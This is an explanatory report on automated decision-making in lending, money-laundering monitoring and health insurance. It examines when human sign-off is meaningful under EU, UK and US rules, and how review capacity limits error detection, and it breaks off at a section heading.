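# Automated decisions in finance, compliance and insurance, and the limits of human sign-off

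## How financial firms automate decisions and where people sign off

Banks, insurers and trading firms use software to decide who gets a loan, which payments look criminal, which medical bills an insurer pays and when to buy or sell. Sometimes the software acts alone, but often it makes a recommendation so strong that people usually follow it. The term "automated decision" covers both. The practice predates the current wave of AI, as lenders have relied on credit scores for decades.

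Many firms still have a person review the software's results, such as a loan officer, a compliance analyst, an insurer's doctor or a trader. Sign-off is the reviewer's formal approval of a result the software has already produced. When nothing takes effect until the reviewer approves it, the arrangement is called "human in the loop". Firms hope that an experienced reviewer will notice when the software has gone wrong. But software can produce results far faster than anyone can read the files behind them, so the value of a sign-off depends on what information the reviewer receives, how much time they have to look at it, and what they can still change. These vary considerably between a loan application, a suspicious payment and a medical claim.

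### A loan application

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to someone, or to insure them, and on what terms. For a mortgage, it involves thoroughly reviewing the applicant's credit, employment history, income and assets, as well as the property, according to Wells Fargo's *Key steps to understand mortgage underwriting*. Lenders in the United States do much of this work with a program called Desktop Underwriter. It belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys home loans from lenders, and it assesses whether Fannie Mae would accept a loan.

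Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), a page of its rulebook, describes the lender's part in the process. The lender enters the application, obtains a credit report and submits the file. The software weighs the borrower's own stake in the property, credit history, cash reserves and income, then issues a recommendation. No single factor decides the result, since low-risk factors can offset high-risk ones. LoanPro's *Automated loan underwriting for lenders who've outgrown manual review* opens by comparing automated underwriting of this general kind, which takes seconds, with manual review, where an application that arrives on a Thursday afternoon may reach an underwriter on Friday and then sit over the weekend. LoanPro sells such software and has reason to stress the contrast, but it is hard to dispute that automated underwriting is much faster.

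The underwriter next sees a findings report, which gives the overall recommendation and lists the remaining steps. Underwriters typically open this report first after the software runs, so they often know its recommendation before going back to the documents. The report may also include "potential red flag" messages about inconsistencies in the file. These messages do not change the recommendation, and Fannie Mae warns lenders that the absence of messages does not relieve anyone of the duty to get the information right.

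On paper, the lender must confirm that the data are accurate, look for damaging information that the software did not analyse, and investigate or decide differently if the file gives grounds for it. Fannie Mae gives the example of a foreclosure that appears in the credit report but that the software failed to detect. An underwriter who reads only the findings report will miss it too. The lender can also correct the software when it is too strict. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) explains that a result of "Refer with Caution" means that the combined risks exceed what Fannie Mae accepts through the program. The lender may still underwrite such a loan by hand, but this depends on whether someone there will spend the hours.

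Until closing, when the borrower signs and the money moves, the lender can correct the data and run the file again. After closing, quality-control staff may find an error and have to work out whether Fannie Mae would still consider the loan eligible with the corrected data, but by then the borrower owes the money. A wrongly refused applicant can apply again or go to another lender, though perhaps too late to buy the same house. Under a rule published by the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, US lenders have 30 days from a completed application to give their answer, so they have far more time to review a decision than the software needs to make it.

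Smaller loans may involve no underwriter. Upstart, a US company whose AI models assess borrowers for banks and investors, reported that 91% of loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 went through with no involvement by its own staff. The figure excludes Upstart's revolving credit line.

### A payment flagged for possible money laundering

Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 in cash several times in two weeks. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals sometimes split deposits to stay below that threshold, which is called structuring. But the deposits could also be the earnings of a busy restaurant.

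US bank regulators coordinate through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). Its examiners' manual on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, describes how a case moves from flag to report. Monitoring software first checks the bank's transactions. Some of it applies rules, such as picking out cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000, or deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. More adaptive systems compare customers with their own past activity or with similar customers. When something stands out, the software produces an alert, a notice that somebody should examine the activity.

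An analyst then reviews the alert alongside the account records and what the bank already knows about the customer, and may search the internet or paid databases. The analyst records a conclusion and may recommend filing a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crime bureau. A second person or a committee usually makes the final decision. The bank does not have to prove a crime. Many alerts have innocent explanations, and FFIEC's examples include property sales, inheritances and gifts.

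The bank has 30 calendar days to file the report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts once someone has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious, not when the software flags the transaction. An unopened alert can therefore wait without using up the deadline, although FFIEC expects the review within a "reasonable period of time". These rules concern only the report about the money. In the deposit example, the cash is already in the account and the customer may have moved it on.

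Mistakes here are hard to undo because the bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a report, and a customer who does not know cannot object. Federal law also shields the bank from civil liability for filing. After repeated reports, the bank may close the account. An analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may never hear of it again. Filing a report does not guarantee a second look either, since US agencies clarified in October 2025, in answers published by the credit-union regulator NCUA (2025), that a firm need not conduct a separate review to see whether the activity continued.

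However carefully analysts review alerts, they also cannot catch transactions that the filter never flags. The FFIEC describes a bank whose filter flags only daily cash transactions over $10,000 and therefore misses typical structuring, such as a series of $9,000 deposits.

### A health insurance claim

In the United States, a claim usually begins when a hospital or doctor's office sends the insurer an electronic bill, with one set of codes for the diagnosis and another for the treatment. Details vary between insurers, but software generally checks whether the patient was insured on the day of treatment, whether the plan includes the treatment, whether the bill is a duplicate and whether the treatment fits the diagnosis. Claims that pass go on to payment, often without anyone looking at them. The rest may go back to the hospital or doctor's office for missing information, be refused automatically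 or wait for a reviewer.

The hard cases depend on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition called for the treatment. Insurers employ nurses and doctors to judge this, and a doctor typically signs a refusal on medical grounds. It matters a great deal whether the doctor sees the full medical record or only a few codes and a proposed reason for refusal. The software takes seconds either way, while reading the record of a long hospital stay can take a doctor much of an hour.

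Whether an appeal can repair a wrong refusal depends on when the insurer refuses. If the patient has already had the treatment, the dispute is about money, and the refusal can be put right if the patient or the hospital appeals and wins. Insurers also require approval in advance for some treatments. A refusal at that point can delay or prevent care, and winning an appeal later does not undo the delay.

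### Rules, scores, language models and agents

The word "software" in these cases covers several quite different things, and a reviewer needs different means to check each of them.

A fixed rule applies a condition that somebody wrote down, such as a dollar threshold, so a reviewer can read it and see whether it fits the case. Statistical scores are less transparent. A credit score or default estimate draws on patterns in past cases, and it can be sound even when the individual outcome is bad, since about one in twenty borrowers with a 5% risk of default will default. A reviewer can rarely tell from one score that it is wrong, but can supply a fact that the model lacked, such as the undetected foreclosure.

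A bank might use a language model to summarise a customer's history or draft the narrative of a suspicious activity report. The text may read well but leave out a crucial document. A reviewer can only find the omission by reading the source documents, which is the work the model was meant to save.

An AI agent carries out a task of several steps and can act in other systems along the way. UiPath (2026), which sells automation software, describes one set of agents that extracts data from loan applications and income documents, and a second set that compares the data with other systems and flags discrepancies for a person. This is a sensible way to save labour, but the person sees only the discrepancies. If the first agent misreads a payslip and the second does not flag the error, the file appears to be correct.

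The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a broader version of this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says the output that reaches a user often rests on intermediate steps and choices the system has already made. Most real systems also mix the types. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, describes financial firms' AI systems as working from built-in rules, automated inputs, system-generated thresholds and, increasingly, inference by models.

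### Four roles for people

Writers on oversight often classify human involvement by how much authority people have. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. In "human-in-command", people keep ultimate authority over the system. In "human-in-the-loop", they take part in its decisions in real time. In "human-on-the-loop", the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene if something looks wrong. The paper places financial fraud detection in this last category.

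To work out who can catch an error, it is more useful to ask when a person gets involved. Some people make the decision themselves and treat the software's output as one input among others, as an underwriter does when working through a "Refer with Caution" file by hand. Others approve a decision before it takes effect, as the insurer's doctor does with a refusal that software has proposed. A trader who supervises an algorithm can intervene during operation, halting orders that go out without individual approval. Other people check afterwards. Bank examiners following FFIEC procedures, for instance, pick an alert and trace it through the bank's entire process.

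The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still prevent the harm. That seems right, but someone who checks afterwards has more time than people who oversee at other stages, and can spend an hour on a single file without holding anyone up.

In practice, the first two roles overlap. A mortgage underwriter formally decides with advice, because the lender must reach its own decision. But if the underwriter starts from the findings report and checks off the remaining steps, the work is closer to approval. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for the extreme form of this shift, and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as though it ran on its own.

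### How approval shrinks to a signature

Human review can become a formality without anyone intending it, and the plainest cause is a volume target. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt compared tax records with the income welfare claimants had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) links this to targets that rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. Banks have had similar problems. When the US Treasury's financial crime bureau penalized HSBC's US bank in 2012, it found that the alert department was severely understaffed, that thousands of alerts were unprocessed, and that staff "often cleared alerts without adequate review" (quoted in CliftonLarsonAllen, 2018).

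Reviewers may also lack the information or the authority to disagree. Poland's employment offices had both problems between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. For recruitment decisions, the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for a person who can really influence the decision before it applies and who has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

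The EDPS notes that people hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. A wrong override is the reviewer's mistake alone, and the record shows it, whereas a reviewer who wrongly accepts the software's answer made the same mistake as the software. Accepting the answer can still bring blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning from the medical literature about the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an opaque system takes the blame for its failure. A reviewer can therefore be held responsible for an error they had little practical power to prevent.

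Most of the EDPS's examples come from public services, policing, medicine and transport. They show that these pressures exist and roughly how they work, but not how common they are in banks and insurance companies. It would be a mistake to assume that every sign-off is a formality, since the EDPS (2026) holds that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs and carries it out.

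### What a working check would have to do

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" when it has a real, positive effect on outcomes. In finance, both depend on whether the reviewer changes the outcome when the software is wrong.

Firms can easily count how often reviewers agree with the software, but this doesn't measure how many of its mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and overrides 20. If those are the 20 wrong ones, the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches) is 100%. If the reviewer instead overrides 20 correct ones, the detection rate is zero and there are now 40 errors. The override rate is 2% in both cases. Similarly, a reviewer who overrides nothing in a month may not be paying attention, or the software may have made no mistakes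 that month.

To prevent harm, a reviewer must notice the error and override the decision in time, and the override must stand. Human review can also lead organisations to test a system less thoroughly, the EDPS warns, because they expect people to catch its errors. In that case, a weak check could leave customers worse off than no check.

Firms also struggle to learn which decisions were wrong. A lender can see when a borrower defaults, but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A firm may learn that its analyst cleared a laundered payment only if the police discover it independently, and an insurer may learn that it wrongly refused a medical claim only if someone appeals.

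## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. A loan officer opens the case, sees a credit score and a one-line reason, and clicks to confirm after 30 seconds. The officer has the authority to override the refusal but has not opened the applicant's payslips or bank statements. Whether the law treats this as a human decision depends on the country, the product and sometimes which company calculated the score. In the EU, a refusal that counts as fully automated may be unlawful, and in the UK it gives the applicant extra rights.

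None of the main rules sets a minimum time for review. In most, the main test is whether the reviewer had real influence over the outcome. The rules differ considerably in how much influence they require and in the consequences for a firm that doesn't meet the requirement.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although Article 22 describes a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if no customer has complained.

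A firm may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as an insurer's might, the firm also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

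The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely takes part before the decision is made. It still applies if a person only hears the customer's objection afterwards, but that hearing is one of the safeguards that make full automation lawful. So a bank can automate small loans without having an employee review every refusal, provided that it has a valid exception and a working way to reopen cases.

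The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in February 2018 that a firm cannot avoid the prohibition on "solely" automated decisions by having a person routinely apply the software's result without influencing it. In their view, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

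The loan officer in the example has the authority to change the result. The weak point is the unopened file.

### When the score itself is the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, made the loan officer's position less important than it had seemed. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the scores to lenders. A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

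The court rejected this argument, which is the standard defence of any system that "only recommends". The judges reasoned that a "decision" under the GDPR can include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. It also affected applicants significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". When a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

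The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not demand an explanation from the scoring company, because it would not have made a decision. They could not get an explanation from the bank either, because banks generally do not know how the score works.

The test in SCHUFA depends on what usually happens to applicants with a given score, not on how one officer handled one file. The override rate is therefore useful as legal evidence, even though it is not a useful measure of quality. If a bank's staff almost never depart from a score, that is evidence that the score plays the determining role, however carefully an individual officer reads the file.

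However, the judges set no percentage at which a lender's reliance on a score becomes "strong". They accepted the German court's finding that lenders relied heavily on SCHUFA's score. They also did not need to decide how much review would make the bank's own refusal a human decision, because the decision they examined was SCHUFA's calculation, which involved no reviewer.

It is also unclear how far the court's reasoning applies within a single firm. Many banks calculate their own scores and have their own staff confirm the results. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker there, because the bank holds the information and can explain it. But the court's broad concept of a decision does not depend on who calculates the score, and a bank could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having a compliant employee approve the model's results. The second argument seems stronger, but the court described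 its concern about circumvention in terms of three separate parties, so a bank could reasonably contest extending the reasoning to a single firm.

OQ's victory did not make credit scoring illegal in Germany. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so the German court still had to determine whether German legislation authorised the scoring. It had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how scores were used but not how they were created.

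### What an explanation must contain

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR guarantees for automated decisions. Another court then had to decide what information the company must give her.

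According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates a credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since few people could make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

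The judgment protects customers, but the information it entitles them to would also help a reviewer. If the loan officer were told that €200 more in monthly income would have turned the refusal into an approval, they would know to check the payslip. An officer who receives only a score and a generic reason has less information than the applicant could legally demand.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22. A bank that adds genuine human review may take its refusals outside that guarantee. Its applicants could then have a weaker claim to know how the software contributed to a decision, even if the review makes the decision better. The SCHUFA ruling reduces this problem where an outside company's score determines the outcome.

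### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so a lender whose officers rely heavily on scores will find it harder to show meaningful human involvement.

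The statute requires meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision. On that wording, a lender would not satisfy the requirement by pointing to the engineers who designed the model or to staff who hear complaints later. The statute sets no minimum for how much a reviewer must read, but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful. The ICO's criteria for recruitment decisions, described earlier, give a fair idea of how the regulator approaches the question.

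The UK has put the older reading of "solely" into statute but reduced the consequences of failing the test. In the EU, a lender whose human review is only nominal must find an exception or stop automating the decision. A UK lender may generally continue, as long as it does not rely on sensitive data such as health records. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A UK lender therefore has less reason to pretend that its officers are making the decisions.

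### The EU AI Act: duties on the maker and the user

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on whether a person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the conditions under which that person works, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. One of the two main high-risk uses in finance is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include motor and home insurance, claims handling (even for health insurance), ordinary trading algorithms or money-laundering filters.

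Article 14 requires the maker of a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

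Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The firm must also monitor how the system operates, although a bank can satisfy that duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. A bank that builds its own scoring model has the duties of both maker and user.

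These articles address the problems described earlier, such as the heavy workloads and limited training of Polish employment advisers, more directly than the GDPR does. An officer with 30 seconds per file could argue that the bank has not given the necessary support. But the duties concern what reviewers are able to do, so a bank could comply on paper by training its officers, giving them an override button and warning them about automation bias, even if they confirm everything the software proposes. Much will depend on how strictly supervisors read "effectively".

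Article 86 of the act also gives people a right to an explanation when a firm bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them. The decision need not be solely automated. For consumer credit, this right should therefore fill much of the gap that can arise when genuine human review takes a decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for high-risk uses of this kind on 2 August 2026, but the EU's amendments of 2025–26 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an old credit model could remain exempt for years.

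### Money-laundering decisions

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, also of 2024, has the most demanding wording. Article 76 allows banks and other covered firms to use automated processing and AI to make decisions about customers, but requires "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that the most serious ones are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions about whether to accept or keep a customer, carry out a one-off transaction, or tighten or relax the checks on a customer. Customers may obtain an explanation and challenge the result, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. The regulation applies from July 2027.

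Under Article 76, a firm cannot rely on the customer's consent or a contract to leave out human intervention. Article 76 also gives the intervention a purpose, which the GDPR's word "solely" does not. The reviewer has to ensure that the decision is accurate, and one who confirms an account closure from a one-line summary can hardly claim to have done so.

The list of decisions covers closing an account but does not mention dismissing an alert. If software decides that a series of $9,000 deposits is harmless, the customer keeps the account and nobody has visibly made a decision. One could argue that this is a decision to maintain the relationship, but on a more natural reading, Article 76 protects customers against wrongful exclusion and does less to catch criminals whom the software has cleared.

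### US banks: guidance without enforcement

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. For banks, the closest equivalent was guidance on model risk management, which is how a bank tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced that guidance. They are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

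The new document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, the OCC's handbook on model risk, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

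According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, the new guidance keeps a looser form of "effective challenge", the principle that someone must be in a position to question a model. The challenger should have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to bring about change. But this person questions the model as a whole, perhaps once before launch and at intervals afterwards. A loan officer confirming one refusal is doing a different job, for which the principle offers little guidance.

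The new text also drops the detailed discussion of override analysis. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to track when staff ignored or reversed a model's output and check whether doing so improved the results. If it did, the model probably needed repair. This was one of the few places where US supervisors connected the reviewer's work with evidence about whether the reviewer or the model was correct. Banks can still do the analysis, and many presumably will.

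The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple fixed rules because they do not meet its definition of a model. If the refusal in the example involved a fixed rule that rejects applicants with a recent bankruptcy, a statistical credit score and a language model's summary of the file, the guidance would cover only the score.

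How much freedom this gives banks is disputed. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit but created a risk by putting nothing in its place, and that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI agents. Orrick points to a footnote that preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. But regulators can use that power much more easily after a large loss than against an officer who reviews too quickly.

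Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination but had so far not required specific practices. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, wrote that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

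In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap left by the April guidance by announcing a framework for the agency's examiners. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it uses "super intelligence" as the new official name for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that controls could grow stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also discloses that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, which is the kind of sign-off examiners will have to assess.

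*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the OCC uses "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" in much the same senses as before. The OCC mentions the practical ability to intervene only in its definition of "human-on-the-loop", although a person who approves decisions needs it just as much. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but it lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved, so an examiner could reasonably ask how many files an officer confirms in an hour.

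In April the regulators also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it is unclear whether they have. The executive summary of the November framework cites the April bulletin but no such request. In late September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) still described federal agencies as having spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

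### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, Regulation B gives lenders 30 days to answer an application and entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Lenders cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet their internal standards.

The duty is the same whether a person or a program decided, but the official commentary on Regulation B sets different rules for finding the reasons. If an employee used judgment, the reasons must relate to the factors the employee actually reviewed. If the lender combines a score with human judgment, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. The loan officer in the example reviewed only the score, so an honest letter would have to give the main factors behind it. A letter that cited the officer's own assessment of the payslips would be false.

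The explanation that Regulation B requires makes refusals easier to contest, since an applicant who reads "insufficient income" can produce a missing payslip. But the regulation sets no standard for the review itself, so a lender can comply by accurately reporting the reasons for a refusal that no one examined.

### Insurers

State regulators supervise US insurers. In December 2023 their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI, which takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it. Roughly half have done so. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, with controls in proportion to the risk to consumers. That risk depends partly on how far people are involved in the final decision.

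That gives insurers an incentive, which regulators may not have intended, to report a human reviewer at the end of the process. An insurer can then argue for lighter controls on its software, whether or not the reviewer catches anything. The bulletin lets regulators ask for evidence during an investigation, but it does not define adequate review. Some states have gone further and passed laws that require a clinician to make the decision when a medical claim is denied.

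The European insurance authority EIOPA published an opinion on AI governance for national supervisors in August 2025. It mainly covers systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as software for motor insurance and claims. EIOPA explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems and adds no new obligations. It expects insurers to assess the risk of each use and choose safeguards to match, including human oversight by trained staff with clear responsibilities. In low-risk cases, other safeguards can make up for less human oversight. This flexibility is sensible for a simple claim such as a cracked windscreen, but insurers make the first judgment about which claims are low-risk.

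### The same 30 seconds under each rule

The table applies these rules to the loan officer's approval. If a rule does not cover loans, the table applies it to an equally quick approval of another kind of decision. The results are interpretations of the texts, and a court or supervisor could disagree with them, particularly for rules that do not yet apply.

| Rule | Decision | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
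| GDPR, Article 22 | Loan refusal | Fails, because the officer did not consider the relevant data. The bank needs an exception. |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Loan refusal | Fails, but the bank may continue if it provides the safeguards. |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Loan refusal | Uncertain. One hasty approval does not prove that the bank chose, trained or supported its reviewers badly. |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Account closure | Fails, and the bank cannot switch to full automation. |
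| US model risk guidance | Loan refusal | No breach. |
| OCC examiner framework | Refusal proposed by an AI agent | Fits the definition of human-in-the-loop. An examiner may ask about volume. |
| Regulation B | Loan refusal | Passes if the letter gives the true reasons behind the score. |
| NAIC bulletin | Life insurance refusal | No breach in itself, but it may undermine the insurer's account of its controls. |
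| EIOPA opinion | Motor claim refusal | Depends on the risk of the claim and the other safeguards. |

The length of a review does not settle any of these cases by itself. If the software refuses an applicant because she is 16, an officer can check everything that matters in ten seconds by confirming her date of birth. An officer could also keep a file open for an hour without looking at it. The 30 seconds still matter as evidence, especially alongside a log showing that nobody opened the documents. The GDPR requires a firm to demonstrate that it complies, so a European bank with such a log would be in a difficult position. An American applicant would usually have no reason to ask for the log.

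Even the stricter rules cover the conditions of the review and rarely its results. A bank can show that its officers are competent, have authority and open every document, and still not know how many wrong refusals they let through. None of these texts expressly requires a firm to measure that. The wording on accuracy in Article 76 comes closest, and supervisors could base such a requirement on it.

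The protections also depend heavily on whom the mistake harms. Article 22 and the AI Act's rules on credit protect individuals, so a small company generally cannot invoke either if the same software wrongly refuses it credit and the same officer confirms the refusal in 30 seconds. If the software wrongly approves a loan that the borrower cannot repay, the borrower is unlikely to contest the decision at the time, so the officer's review may be the only check before the lender pays out the money.

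## How many decisions people can check

A reviewer can catch an error only if there is time to find it. Review capacity is the number of decisions a team can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a bank has 12 reviewers who each spend 7 hours a day on cases, and its software makes 10,000 decisions a day. The team has 84 hours, or 302,400 seconds:

time per case = reviewer time ÷ decisions = 302,400 seconds ÷ 10,000 ≈ 30 seconds

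The loan officer in the earlier example spent about this long confirming a refusal. If a proper review takes 8 minutes, the team can examine 630 cases a day, or 6.3% of the total. The bank would need 191 reviewers to examine every case.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of decisions, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the time reviewers have. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some decisions or give each one less attention. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size. If that team used to check 10% of decisions, it can now check 2%.

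Hiring more reviewers helps, but perhaps not for long. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the team delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The calculation is about institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit more work. A bank has more control over its load because it chooses which products to automate, although it can't decide how many payments its customers make.

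### Glancing at everything or examining a few

How should the team spend its 84 hours? The number of errors that get past it is

missed errors = N × e × (1 − r × d)

where N is the number of decisions, e is the share the software gets wrong, r is the share that people review and d is the detection rate. With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 2%, the software makes 200 errors a day. The table compares three plans. Its detection rates are assumptions, and a later section covers the rates that experiments have measured.

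| Plan | Share of errors reviewed | Assumed detection rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| Examine 630 at random | 6.3% | 70% | about 9 | about 191 |
| Examine the 630 riskiest | 50% | 70% | 70 | 130 |

In the last row, r is the share of errors in the reviewed group, because the ranking is designed to concentrate errors there. The row assumes that the riskiest 630 cases contain half of all errors.

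On these numbers, glancing at everything catches more errors than carefully examining a random sample. Glancing would only have to catch 4.4% of errors to match the random sample, but 35% to match the ranked review. Ranking therefore matters far more here than whether people check quickly or carefully, though even the best plan misses 130 errors a day.

The assumed chances of finding an error, 10% in a 30-second look and 70% in 8 minutes, are roughly consistent under a formula from search theory. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this formula, in which the chance of finding an error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k). Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate, and k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If 8 minutes gives a 70% chance, k is about 6.6 minutes and a 30-second look gives about 7%, close to the assumed 10%.

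The formula favours short looks because it always treats the first seconds of a search as the most productive. This assumes that the search starts at once. If the error is in a payslip that takes a minute to open and read, a 30-second look will never find it. A glance is more useful for errors that show on the summary screen, such as an impossible date of birth. Some errors may survive any amount of review, so *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes a minimum miss rate in its version of the formula.

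Patent examination offers evidence that people decide differently when they have less time. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used data on more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 to follow US examiners through promotions that cut their time for each application. As that time fell by roughly half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and the share of patents they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The inventors of those patents were also less likely to win protection in Europe and Japan, which suggests that some of the extra grants were mistakes.

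Patent examiners must grant a patent unless they can give reasons to refuse it, so they are more likely to approve an application when they are short of time. A reviewer who must justify every override of an automated decision is in much the same position. But examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, so the study can't show what happens when a reviewer has only 30 seconds.

### What a ranking leaves out

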